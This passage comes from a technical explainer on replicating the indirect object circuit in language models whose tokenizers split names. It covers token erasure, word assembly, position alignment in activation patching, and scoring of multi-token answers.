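All three models use rotary position encoding, yet Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest in a sharp rise in its middle and late layers. The quarter recovered early seems to matter most. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from Llama's residual stream from an early layer onwards, accuracy dropped a lot, but removing them only after the later rise had little effect.

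Qwen recovered the smallest share of tokens but lost the least accuracy, so this score is a poor guide to which family handles split text best. Model size also confounds the comparison. On the same questions, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points, while the 7B version lost 2.3. The Llama model was the smallest of the three in the table, so its large drop may have little to do with its family.

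Yang and colleagues do agree with Busigin and Pinter about where the process begins. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models.

### Looking a word up or computing it

Busigin and Pinter worked only with words that have a token of their own. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, also studied words that the tokenizer itself splits. Such a word has no embedding to compare with, so they used the model to decode the vector at the word's last piece. They inserted this vector, as if it were a token, into a new prompt to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases.

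This is strong evidence that the last token carries the whole word, because the new prompt contains none of the earlier pieces. Kaplan and colleagues then added such vectors to Llama 2's vocabulary as new tokens, training only a small adjustment to the new entries. The model could read and produce the new tokens, and its overall accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell only from 52.2% to 51.9%.

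For 22.6% of the split words, no layer gave a vector that the model could repeat. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent these words as units. It may instead represent them in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B had similar curves with different peaks.

To explain the results, Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model stores an inner lexicon in its MLPs. In their account, attention first gathers the pieces of a split word, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word. In layers 1 and 2 of Llama 2, the last token of a two-token word attends to the word's first token more than a single-token word attends to the word before it. In layers 3 to 17, the reverse is true.

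Kaplan and colleagues tested the MLPs on single-token words that they had split at a suffix, such as "eat" + "ing". For each word, they found the MLP outputs that already decoded to the whole word, in about 5% of layers, and set them to zero. The share of words they could decode from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs made almost no difference. The test is partly circular, because they removed the outputs that point towards the word's embedding and then checked whether the residual stream still pointed there.

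A test on capital cities avoids that problem by scoring the model's answer instead. Llama 2 named the right capital for 95% of intact country names and for 88% of the same names split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, while removing the outputs that decoded to the country's name lowered it to 41%. So the model relies on those outputs when it uses the name.

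Busigin and Pinter conclude that Llama 2's layer 1 MLP composes a split word continuously rather than retrieving a stored entry. When they multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1 and then declined, with no threshold or sudden step.

That conclusion seems too strong. If an MLP retrieved a stored vector and added it to the residual stream, scaling that vector would also change the final state gradually. A better test would vary the MLP's *input*, for example by blending the signal from "po" into the signal from "err", and check whether the output switches abruptly from one word to the other. The two accounts are also more similar than their wording suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the word in more than one layer.

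The dispute makes little difference to where a replicator should look, since both accounts start with attention in the first few layers and then involve the MLPs. The papers report different depths, from layer 2 in Busigin and Pinter's patching to layer 15 in one of Kaplan and colleagues' decoding experiments, but they measure different things. The last position already holds most of the information that determines the final result by layer 2, but its vector takes longer to resemble the word's input embedding.

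### Token erasure

As a model combines the tokens of a word, the individual tokens become harder to recover from its activations. Feucht and colleagues found this in 2024 by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from an activation. For every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they trained separate probes to predict the current token, each of the three previous tokens, and the next token. At the last token of "Star Wars", for example, the probe for the current token should predict "Wars", and the probe for one place back should predict "Star".

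They tested the probes on factual prompts about particular subjects, keeping only those that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2), and on multi-token words and names from 500 Wikipedia articles. At the last token of a subject, word or name, the probes' accuracy fell steeply in the early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. The drop was much milder at the first and middle tokens of a subject. When a subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it almost perfectly.

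At the last token of a split word or name, models rapidly lose information about which tokens made it up, an effect called token erasure. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. Both Llama models show token erasure.

The information is still there in principle, but a linear probe can no longer read it directly from the last token, so "erasure" overstates what happens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models map different inputs to different activations, and reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations.

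The right transformation can make some of the information detectable again. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) multiplied vectors from the last tokens of words in Llama 2 7B by the combined weights of selected attention heads. With heads that copy meanings, Athens − Greece + China gave Beijing, and this kind of arithmetic reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. With heads that copy exact tokens, coding − code + dance gave dancing. The same vector therefore holds information about both meaning and written form, and what a researcher finds in it depends on the transformation they use.

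#### The erasure score

In the 2024 study, Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for groups of tokens that a model treats as a unit. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q, the erasure score is:

score = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

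The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i = −1 and i = −2. A term counts as positive if its token lies inside the sequence and as negative if its token comes before it.

Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", which gives the score seven terms. Four of them raise the score when the model loses information about the name's own tokens: "Cal", "g" and "ary" at the position of "ary", and "Cal" at the position of "g". The other three lower the score when the model loses information, at "Cal" and "g", about tokens from before the name. The score is therefore high if the model loses information about the name's tokens but keeps information about the tokens before it.

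Feucht and colleagues cut each document into non-overlapping sequences, taking the highest scores first, and listed the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. The two models gave very different lists for the same 500 Wikipedia articles:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,256 |
| Sequences recovered | 1,808 | 892 |
| Share of these that are multi-token words or names | 44.9% | 5% |
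| Share of all multi-token words in the text that the method found | about 1.6% | about 0.1% |

Vocabulary size may explain the difference. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so it already includes many words that Llama 2 has to assemble from several tokens. The multi-token sequences that Llama 3 treats as units would then be longer, and its list does contain phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income".

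Feucht and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. They counted more multi-token words in the Wikipedia text for Llama 3 (91,935) than for Llama 2 (80,606). But they separated words only at white space, so a single-token word with a comma attached could count as a two-token word, and such cases may make up much of the total. The probes are another possible cause, because Llama 3's had to distinguish four times as many tokens, apparently with no more training text, which could make the scores noisier.

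The 5% describes the list that the method produced and doesn't show that Llama 3 rarely assembles words. The probes showed clear erasure at the last tokens of Llama 3's multi-token words. Because the method recovered so few words in either model, a name's absence from the list is almost no evidence about whether the model treats it as a unit.

The results may not extend to years, either. Feucht and colleagues left dates and quantities out of their tests on Wikipedia names because they thought the models might process digits differently. In a replication of the greater-than task, a model may not fuse the tokens 1, 7, 3 and 2 the way it fuses the pieces of "Calgary".

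### Two ways to copy a name

In the indirect object task, a model could copy a name split into several tokens either token by token or as a whole. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that different attention heads do these two kinds of copying.

Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice, followed each time by a word such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The second copy of the word stops after "w". They took a head's output from the position just before that "w" and patched it into a prompt in which the first copy was missing, so that the model had nothing to copy from. If the patch raised the probability of "ax", the head had contributed to a token two places ahead and was probably copying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction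 heads, which copy individual tokens, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

When Llama 2 7B is about to repeat a word such as "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to produce, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token. By that token, the model has combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

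Feucht and colleagues then replaced the heads' outputs with average values and asked the model to copy or translate lists of ten words. Without the concept induction heads, Llama 2 got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Without the token induction heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but still handled the tasks that depend on meaning. It still copied ordinary English words after losing either kind of head, presumably because the other kind took over. So if removing one set of copying heads changes nothing in a replication, those heads may still play a part.

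Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved much like Llama 2. The results were less clear in Pythia 6.9B because removing the token induction heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they point out that Pythia was trained on far less text, so the two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

The distinction between copying a token and copying a word could matter a lot for the indirect object task. Feucht and colleagues found it to be weaker for single-token words, where the two are nearly the same. All the names in the original GPT-2 experiments were single tokens, so those experiments couldn't have distinguished the two kinds of copying. When Llama's tokenizer splits a name, concept induction heads may do more of the copying, which would change the list of important heads even if the algorithm stayed the same. This is a prediction, because Feucht and colleagues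 didn't run the indirect object task.

Split names may also add components at the end of the circuit. Once the model has selected a whole name, it has to convert that name back into tokens and produce the first one. The 2024 paper on token erasure describes earlier work that found late-layer neurons that seem to do this conversion. For example, one such neuron might respond to "st" and promote "rag" as part of producing "straggler".

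### Reading a circuit found with split names

Suppose a replication of the indirect object task on Llama 2 7B uses split names and finds that heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 are important. Busigin and Pinter's results suggest that the most likely reason is that these heads help assemble the names from their tokens. Word assembly is also the most likely explanation if the MLPs in layers 0 to 3 are important or, for names of three or more tokens, if components up to about layer 6 are. GPT-2 Large and XL need 13 to 17 layers to assemble words of three or four tokens, so assembly could overlap with the indirect object task, and depth alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

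The choice of names also affects which of these components patching identifies, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the two names share their last piece, the layer 1 attention heads should stand out. If they share their first piece, those heads carry almost none of the difference, and the MLP should stand out instead. Two researchers replicating a circuit with different lists of names could thus report different early components for the same model and tokenizer.

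In rotary models, the last token of a split word has received most of the relevant information from the first token by layer 1 or 2. Patching the first token of a name in a middle layer may therefore have no effect even though the model depends on that name, so choosing which positions to patch requires as much care as choosing which components to patch. Some information remains at the earlier tokens, and token induction heads can still copy from them.

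Token-level probes call for similar caution. A probe trained to detect "Cal" may fail at the last token of "Calgary" in layer 9, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the name. A better test is to insert that token's vector into a new prompt, as Kaplan and colleagues did. If the model can then repeat the name, the vector encodes it, but a failure to repeat it is inconclusive.

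Sometimes the model fails to assemble a name from its tokens, and every later step works with a bad input. Low accuracy on the task would then reflect how the tokenizer split the name rather than the model's ability to track who gave what to whom. Busigin and Pinter offer a way to predict such failures. In Llama 2, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 2 separates the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth with an AUROC of 0.94, or 0.97 when the words appear in natural sentences.

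All of Busigin and Pinter's measurements, including this one, apply only to words that also exist as one token, because canonicity needs the intact token as a reference. They also converted their word lists to lower case, so the lists contain no capitalized names. Artificial splits are a useful experimental control because they change the tokens but keep the word the same, though they may be a poor model of natural splits. Llama 2's training data often included "Hawai" + "i" and would rarely, if ever, have included "ta" + "ble", so the model may handle natural splits better. But the names that a tokenizer splits tend to be rarer, and the model may have learned less about them.

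Kaplan and colleagues and the 2024 erasure study did test naturally split words, and both found that the last token comes to represent the whole word. Neither identified the attention heads that combine the pieces. A replicator therefore still has to check whether the heads that Busigin and Pinter found do this for naturally split names. One way is to give the model the same names in a different task, such as repeating them. Heads that matter just as much there are probably assembling or copying the name, not working out who received the drink.

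## Aligning positions and scoring answers of several tokens

Keeping names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens creates two technical problems for a replication. Activation patching requires each position in one prompt to have a counterpart in the other, and the usual logit difference requires a single-token answer.

### What goes wrong when the prompts differ in length

Patching normally copies a vector from a numbered position in one run to the same numbered position in another. Suppose the clean prompt contains "Mary", which is one token, and the altered prompt contains "Marina", which the tokenizer splits in two:

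| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | When | Mary | and | John | went | to |
| Altered prompt | When | Mar | ina | and | John | went |

The two prompts are misaligned from position 3 onwards, so patching position 4 from the clean run puts the vector for "John" where the altered prompt has "and". The software gives no error message. The effect may be large because the model now has two vectors for "John" and none for "and", but it is unrelated to how the model uses Marina's name.

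Matching positions by role instead of number fixes most of this problem. A smaller one remains in GPT-2, because copying the activation for "John" from position 4 to position 5 also copies the learned vector for position 4. Llama and Gemma have no such vectors, so this kind of patch is safer there.

Some researchers drop prompt pairs whose token counts differ. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged prompts, excludes deleted words and inserted distractions from its patching analysis because they change the token count. It keeps replaced words and misspellings only when both versions of the prompt have the same number of tokens. A misspelling often splits a word into more tokens, so this filter probably favors the mildest misspellings.

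### Equal-length substitutes

The cleanest solution is to replace a name only with another name that has the same number of tokens in that model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe several ways to alter an indirect object prompt, one of which changes one or more names but keeps the sentence structure, so "John and Mary … John" becomes "John and Alice … John" or "Alice and Bob … Alice". Patching between such prompts shows where the model represents the identity of the names. It can't show where the model represents that a name is repeated, because both prompts repeat a name.

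These prompts automatically have equal lengths when each name is a single token. If the tokenizer splits names, the replicator has to group them by token count and replace each name with one from the same group.

Matching names by letter count is not enough to align their tokens. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models infer what a drug does from parts of its name. They built made-up names such as "dimicillin" from parts as long as those of real names such as "ampicillin". Both names have ten letters, but a tokenizer may still split them into different numbers of tokens.

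Matching by token count leaves a smaller and less typical set of prompts. The groups of equal-length names also differ between models, since a name with two tokens in Llama 2 may have one in Gemma 2. Two replications that each follow the equal-length rule may therefore use different names.

Padding keeps all the names but creates unnatural text. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled DeepSeek R1 models, divides each prompt into segments and adds padding tokens to the left of the shorter segment until the lengths match. The padding can change the model's answer, so the study discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in either direction after alignment. Padding seems a poor choice for split names because the heads that attend to the preceding token help assemble words, and a padding token just before "Mary" would occupy the position they attend to.

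### Patching the last token or the whole name

If the two names have different numbers of tokens, a replicator can patch just the last token of each, since the model gathers information about the whole name there.

Aligning names at their last token can miss what the model reads from earlier tokens. In the indirect object task, the model has to produce the first piece of the name, and token induction heads may copy that piece from the name's first token.

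Patching every token of the name avoids that gap. If both names have three tokens, the replicator copies all three vectors. If one has two and the other three, the replicator needs a rule for pairing them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts in which amounts of money and lengths of time vary in token count. It matches fixed markers in the template, such as section headings, exactly and interpolates between them to pair the remaining positions. This is reasonable for a long passage, where being off by one token matters little. In a name of two or three tokens, it could put a vector from a middle token at the last position, where the model normally represents the whole name. Matching last token to last token is more sensible for names, though any extra token then has no obvious counterpart.

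Whole-name patches are also less precise. Copying the entire residual stream at all of a name's tokens in an early layer amounts to replacing the name in the prompt, so it reveals little about what each component does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* avoids the extreme form of this problem by patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Patching a single head's output across the whole name is more informative because it leaves the rest of the model's state unchanged.

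### Ignoring position

Many automatic methods avoid alignment by giving each connection one score for the whole prompt. A widely used one is edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). An edge is a connection from one component, *u*, to a later one, *v*. Patching every edge separately would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect of each patch:

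g(e) ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of *u* on the clean prompt and z*_u is its output on the altered prompt. M measures the answer, usually as the logit difference, and ∇_v M is the gradient of M with respect to the input to *v*. The estimate is large if the edge carries something that differs between the two prompts and M is sensitive to that difference.

Syed and colleagues warn that the method fails if the gradient is zero. A tokenizer can cause this by giving the right and wrong names the same first token. The usual logit difference and its gradient are then always zero, so every edge gets a score of zero and the method finds no circuit.

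Adding up an edge's scores over all positions creates two further problems, which Haklay and colleagues call cancellation and overestimation. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, although it matters a great deal at both. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task in two ways. One ranking added up the absolute scores, so that positive and negative values could not cancel. The other added the scores across positions first and took the absolute value afterwards. As a control, they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. For overestimation, they compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest one:

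| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the most important edges depends on how the researcher treats position, even though GPT-2 encodes every name as one token. In a model that splits names, each name adds more positions where scores can cancel or add up. Ignoring position removes the need to align prompts, but the result can still depend on the tokenizer.

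### Schemas

Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching, a version that keeps positions separate. It adds edges between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. At each position, a head uses that position's query vector and the key and value vectors from every position it can attend to. Haklay and colleagues replace one of these vectors with its counterpart from the altered prompt, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient at that output. This gives each head separate scores for the information it takes from "Mary" and from "John".

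Scores for individual positions are hard to average over prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a labelling of prompt parts by role. Their hand-made schema for the indirect object task divides the prompt into nine spans:

When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

A span can contain any number of tokens, so "Marina" fills the same span as "Mary". The method first computes the edge scores on the real tokens of each prompt. It then adds up the scores of all edges that connect the same components and run between the same two spans, and finally averages over the prompts:

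score(e) = (1 / |D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

D is the set of prompts, and |D| is the number of prompts. The outer sum covers each prompt *x*. The inner sum covers the token-level edges *e′* that belong to the schema-level edge *e* in that prompt, and g_x(e′) is the score of each. As an invented example, suppose a head at the final "to" reads from the right name. In one prompt, the edge from "Mar" scores 0.1 and the edge from "ina" scores 0.5, for a total of 0.6. In another, the edge from "Mary" scores 0.4. The schema-level score is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5.

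To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues convert it back to the tokens of each prompt. If the circuit includes the edge from the name to "to", they keep the edges from "Mar" and "ina" in the first prompt and the edge from "Mary" in the second. They remove the edges outside the circuit and check how often the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's.

A schema could also help with the problem of word assembly. When a head moves information from "Mar" to "ina", the edge starts and ends in the name's span, but when a later head reads the finished name, the edge leaves the span. These edges get separate scores, so a replicator could exclude the edges within the span before comparing a circuit with GPT-2's. Haklay and colleagues didn't use schemas this way, and edges within a span may also do other work, so a replicator would need to check the method on a second task.

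#### How well schemas work

To test the method, Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. In both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, the position-aware circuits for the indirect object task matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position.

Haklay and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas from 15 sample prompts and label the tokens of every prompt. In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the model under study. For Llama 3 8B, circuits based on the automatic schemas were slightly more faithful than those based on the hand-made schema, which followed the roles found in GPT-2. They suggest that a schema designed for GPT-2 may not suit Llama 3 and recommend tailoring schemas to each model. The evidence for this is weak, because their appendix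 reports no apparent significant difference between the schemas in Llama 3 across three runs of the procedure. A replicator can reasonably start with the GPT-2 schema.

Automatic labelling also varied between runs. Without the mask, Claude validly labelled 48.1% of one set of GPT-2 prompts in one run and 92.4% in another. A replication that fills a template with names does not need this step, because the script can record where each name starts and ends. It then only has to assign each token to a span and flag any token that crosses a boundary.

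The two models did not perform the task equally well:

| Order of names | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right name first ("Mary and John … John") | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| Right name second ("John and Mary … John") | 87.1% | 73.4% |

A model as large as Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be worse at keeping track of two people. Its tokenizer may have split some of the names, which came from a dataset built for GPT-2's tokenizer, or the model may often have continued with a word other than a name. Reporting accuracy separately for intact and split names would help distinguish these explanations. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that each model answered correctly, so the two circuits come from different selections of prompts. If Llama 3 fails mainly on split names, its circuit describes how it handles the intact ones.

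#### Where schemas fall short

The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John" need separate schemas and give two circuits. Haklay and colleagues point out that one schema could cover both if the two names shared a span, but that would mix the signals from the right name and the wrong one.

Adding up scores within a span also brings back cancellation on a smaller scale. If an edge scores +0.5 at "Mar" and −0.5 at "ina", its total is zero. Even when nothing cancels, a total of 0.6 doesn't show which piece contributed it. Saving the token-level scores requires no extra computation, because the method already produces them. Alternatively, a replicator can give the last piece of a name its own span and put any earlier pieces in another. The span for earlier pieces would be empty for single-token names, which the method permits.

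There is no standard for what makes a good schema, so two replications may also differ in their choice of spans, and each should be published with its schema.

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

Most circuit studies still look only at an answer's first token. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) follows this convention for multi-token answers. The convention works when the two answers being compared begin with different tokens, and it focuses the analysis on the point where the model selects one of them. When both answers begin with the same token, the whole of each answer must be scored.

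The chain rule of probability provides one. The probability of "Marina" is the probability of "Mar" after the prompt, multiplied by the probability of "ina" after the prompt and "Mar". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

S(Marina) = log P(Mar | prompt) + log P(ina | prompt, Mar)

The experimenter supplies "Mar" as part of the input when measuring "ina", whatever the model would have written itself. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that take both images and text read bar charts, uses this score for patching because its answers include numbers of several tokens. It replaces the logit difference with a margin and then measures how much of the margin a patch restores:

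M = S(right answer) − S(wrong answer)

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_clean − M_altered)

R is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean result and 0 if it changes nothing. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the clean prompt in all three runs. For single-token answers, M equals the usual logit difference, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token at that position. Results with the new score are therefore directly comparable with the old ones for GPT-2.

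As an invented example, take "When Marina and Marcus went to the store, Marcus gave a drink to", with the names split into "Mar" + "ina" and "Mar" + "cus". The altered prompt has Marina giving the drink, so its right answer is Marcus. Suppose the model gives "Mar" a probability of 0.80 in every run:

| Run | P(ina after Mar) | P(cus after Mar) | Usual logit difference | Margin M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
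| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.89 |
| Altered | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | −2.89 |
| Altered, with patch | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the clean run, Marina has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and Marcus 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Marina is 18 times as likely, which gives a log-probability margin of ln 18 = 2.89. The patch restores (0.69 + 2.89) / (2.89 + 2.89) = 62% of the margin, while the usual logit difference is zero in every run.

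The shared first token cancels out of the margin, so adding "Mar" to the end of the prompt and taking an ordinary logit difference between "ina" and "cus" gives the same result. The model predicts "ina" at the position of the added "Mar", one step after "to", so that is where to patch. A head that copies the chosen name has to act there, and patching it only at "to" would make it look unimportant.

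If the names begin with different tokens, the whole-answer score combines two measurements. For "Marina" against "John", the first term measures which person the model predicts, and the second measures whether it can complete "Marina" after the first token. A head that only helps complete the name would still raise the total. Reporting the terms separately avoids counting such a head among those that help select the person.

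An answer's score needs a correction when the answer is also the beginning of a longer word or number. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) scores whole numbers from 0 to 24, and without a correction "1" would get credit whenever the model was about to write "12". The study's intended rule multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the next token is not a digit. Similarly, if a tokenizer builds "Anna" from "Ann" and "a", the score for "Ann" should include the probability that the name ends there.

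### The bias against longer names

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a sum of log-probabilities tends to favor answers with fewer tokens, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes for multiple-choice tests. For example, a model that is equally inclined to name John or Marina might give "John" and "Mar" a probability of 0.40 each. If "ina" follows "Mar" with a probability of 0.90, Marina ends up with 0.36, and her log-probability margin over John is −0.11. If "Mar" were instead followed by two tokens with a probability of 0.80 each, the margin would be −0.45.

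Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, measured how strong this bias can be. Their models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one. These are the accuracies of a model with 160 million parameters:

| Score | Equal length | Right sentence longer | Right sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
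| Sum of log-probabilities | 88.20% | 60.77% | 95.62% |
| Average per token | 88.20% | 96.78% | 66.19% |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 88.20% | 81.60% | 87.55% |

The longer and shorter groups contain different sentences, which may not be equally hard, but a difference in difficulty can't explain why the pattern reverses when only the score changes. Liu and colleagues also trained two otherwise matching models with other tokenizers. With a tokenizer that merges characters into words, the summed score gave 52.85% when the right sentence was longer and 98.73% when it was shorter. The size of the gap therefore varies with the tokenizer.

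Averaging per token, the obvious correction, thus overcorrects. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing by the answer's length in bytes instead, which at least gives every model the same divisor for the same name. Liu and colleagues prefer improving the formula to discarding unequal pairs, since many grammatical contrasts require sentences of different lengths. In the indirect object task, however, a replicator can choose the names freely, so pairing each right name with a wrong one of equal token count is simpler than tuning a formula.

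Equal token counts remove the penalty for length, but some names are still easier to finish than others. Using each pair twice, with the roles swapped, corrects for this. If Marina has an advantage of 0.2 over another two-token name for reasons unrelated to the story, the margin is 0.2 too high when Marina is the right answer and 0.2 too low when Marina is the wrong one, so the errors cancel in the average.

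The bias distorts the recovery score R less than it distorts accuracy, because a fixed penalty for a longer name shifts all three margins by the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from another. It doesn't cancel if the patch changes how well the model completes the name, as a patch to the early layers easily could in a model whose tokenizer splits names.

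## Rebuilding the indirect object task

Equal-length pairs, schemas and whole-answer scores let researchers run the indirect object task on names that are split into multiple tokens. It is less clear whether the GPT-2 circuit could process these names, because several of its steps treat a name as a single token.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues describe each head in the circuit by the token position where it acts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", there are five such positions:

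- IO: "Mary", the indirect object and right answer
- S1: the first "John", who is the subject
- S1+1: "went", the token after the first "John"
- S2: the second "John"
- END: "to", where the model predicts the next token

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting both from 0.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
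| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | copies the subject's identity to the next token |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | also signals the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steers the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copies the remaining name to the output |
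| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | the names | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | varies | takes over if the name movers are removed |

The model detects the repeated name in two ways. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first. An induction head attends from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", because a previous-token head has already copied information about "John" to that position.

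The S-inhibition heads then bring two signals to the final position. The position signal gives the location of the first "John", and the token signal gives the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal but keeps the token signal. Using random names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. A simple formula fits the results:

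logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, because patching from prompts with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

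The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" (average attention weight 0.59) and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's weights and converted the result into token scores. For every name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

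### Which steps depend on one-token names

Wang and colleagues used 100 English first names and 20 common words each for places and objects, all one token long. They said they chose one-token words because of how they removed heads. They replaced a head's output with its average at the same position over other prompts from the same template, which makes sense only if that position has the same role in every prompt. A schema would solve this problem, but the circuit's steps also depend on one-token names.

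If a tokenizer splits the names in "When Marina and Joanna went to the store, Joanna gave a drink to" into "Mar" + "ina" and "Jo" + "anna", the correct next token is "Mar". Nobody seems to have traced the circuit on such prompts, so the effects of the split on each step of the circuit have to be inferred from experiments with one-token names or on other tasks.

**Detecting the repeat.** Head 0.1, one of the duplicate-token heads, appears to be the head that Kamoda and colleagues found to match identical tokens, so it compares tokens rather than names. It should still work when Joanna is the repeated name, since both "Jo" and "anna" appear twice. If Marcus is repeated and the other name is Marina, only "cus" distinguishes the repeated name, because both names start with "Mar". Names that share a last token, such as "Marina" and "Katrina", could be worse because the later heads probably read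 the name from its last token. In a model such as Llama 2, which combines the pieces of two-token words by about layer 2, later heads could instead compare whole names.

The induction heads would also behave differently at each piece. At the second "Jo", an induction head should attend to the first "anna", because that token followed "Jo" before. This helps the model complete the name, but the head isn't yet attending to the word after it. The head should attend to that word, "went", only at the second "anna", which matches its behavior in the original circuit. A researcher who patches only the first piece of the repeated name could conclude that the head has a different function.

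When the repeated name splits into several tokens, the S-inhibition heads have to steer the name movers away from all of them. If "Joanna" splits into "Jo" and "anna" and the heads suppress only "anna", a name mover can still copy "Jo", the first token of the wrong answer. Each extra token in the repeated name also adds one token to the distance between its two mentions, as does each extra token in the other person's name if that name stands between them. The model routinely handles varying distances, but averaging activations over names of different lengths could blur the position signal the researcher is trying to measure.

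**Copying the other name.** In GPT-2, a name mover attends to a token and raises the score of that same token. If it did this at "ina", where the model probably represents the whole name "Marina", it would promote "ina" instead of "Mar". The head could instead copy "Mar" directly or copy the whole name from "ina". Feucht and colleagues found both kinds of copying in Llama 2 on other tasks. Once the model has produced "Mar", ordinary induction can supply "ina", since "ina" followed "Mar" earlier in the prompt.

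Wang and colleagues' copying test would need two changes to handle split names. It should look for "Mar" among the top tokens when the head reads from "ina", and it should use the vector from a layer where the model has finished assembling the name. Their test used the vector after the first MLP, which is probably too early for split names in GPT-2 small. Without these changes, a head that copies names correctly could fail the test.

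### Choosing the names

A replicator has four main options:

| Names | What the replicator gains | What the replicator loses |
|---|---|---|
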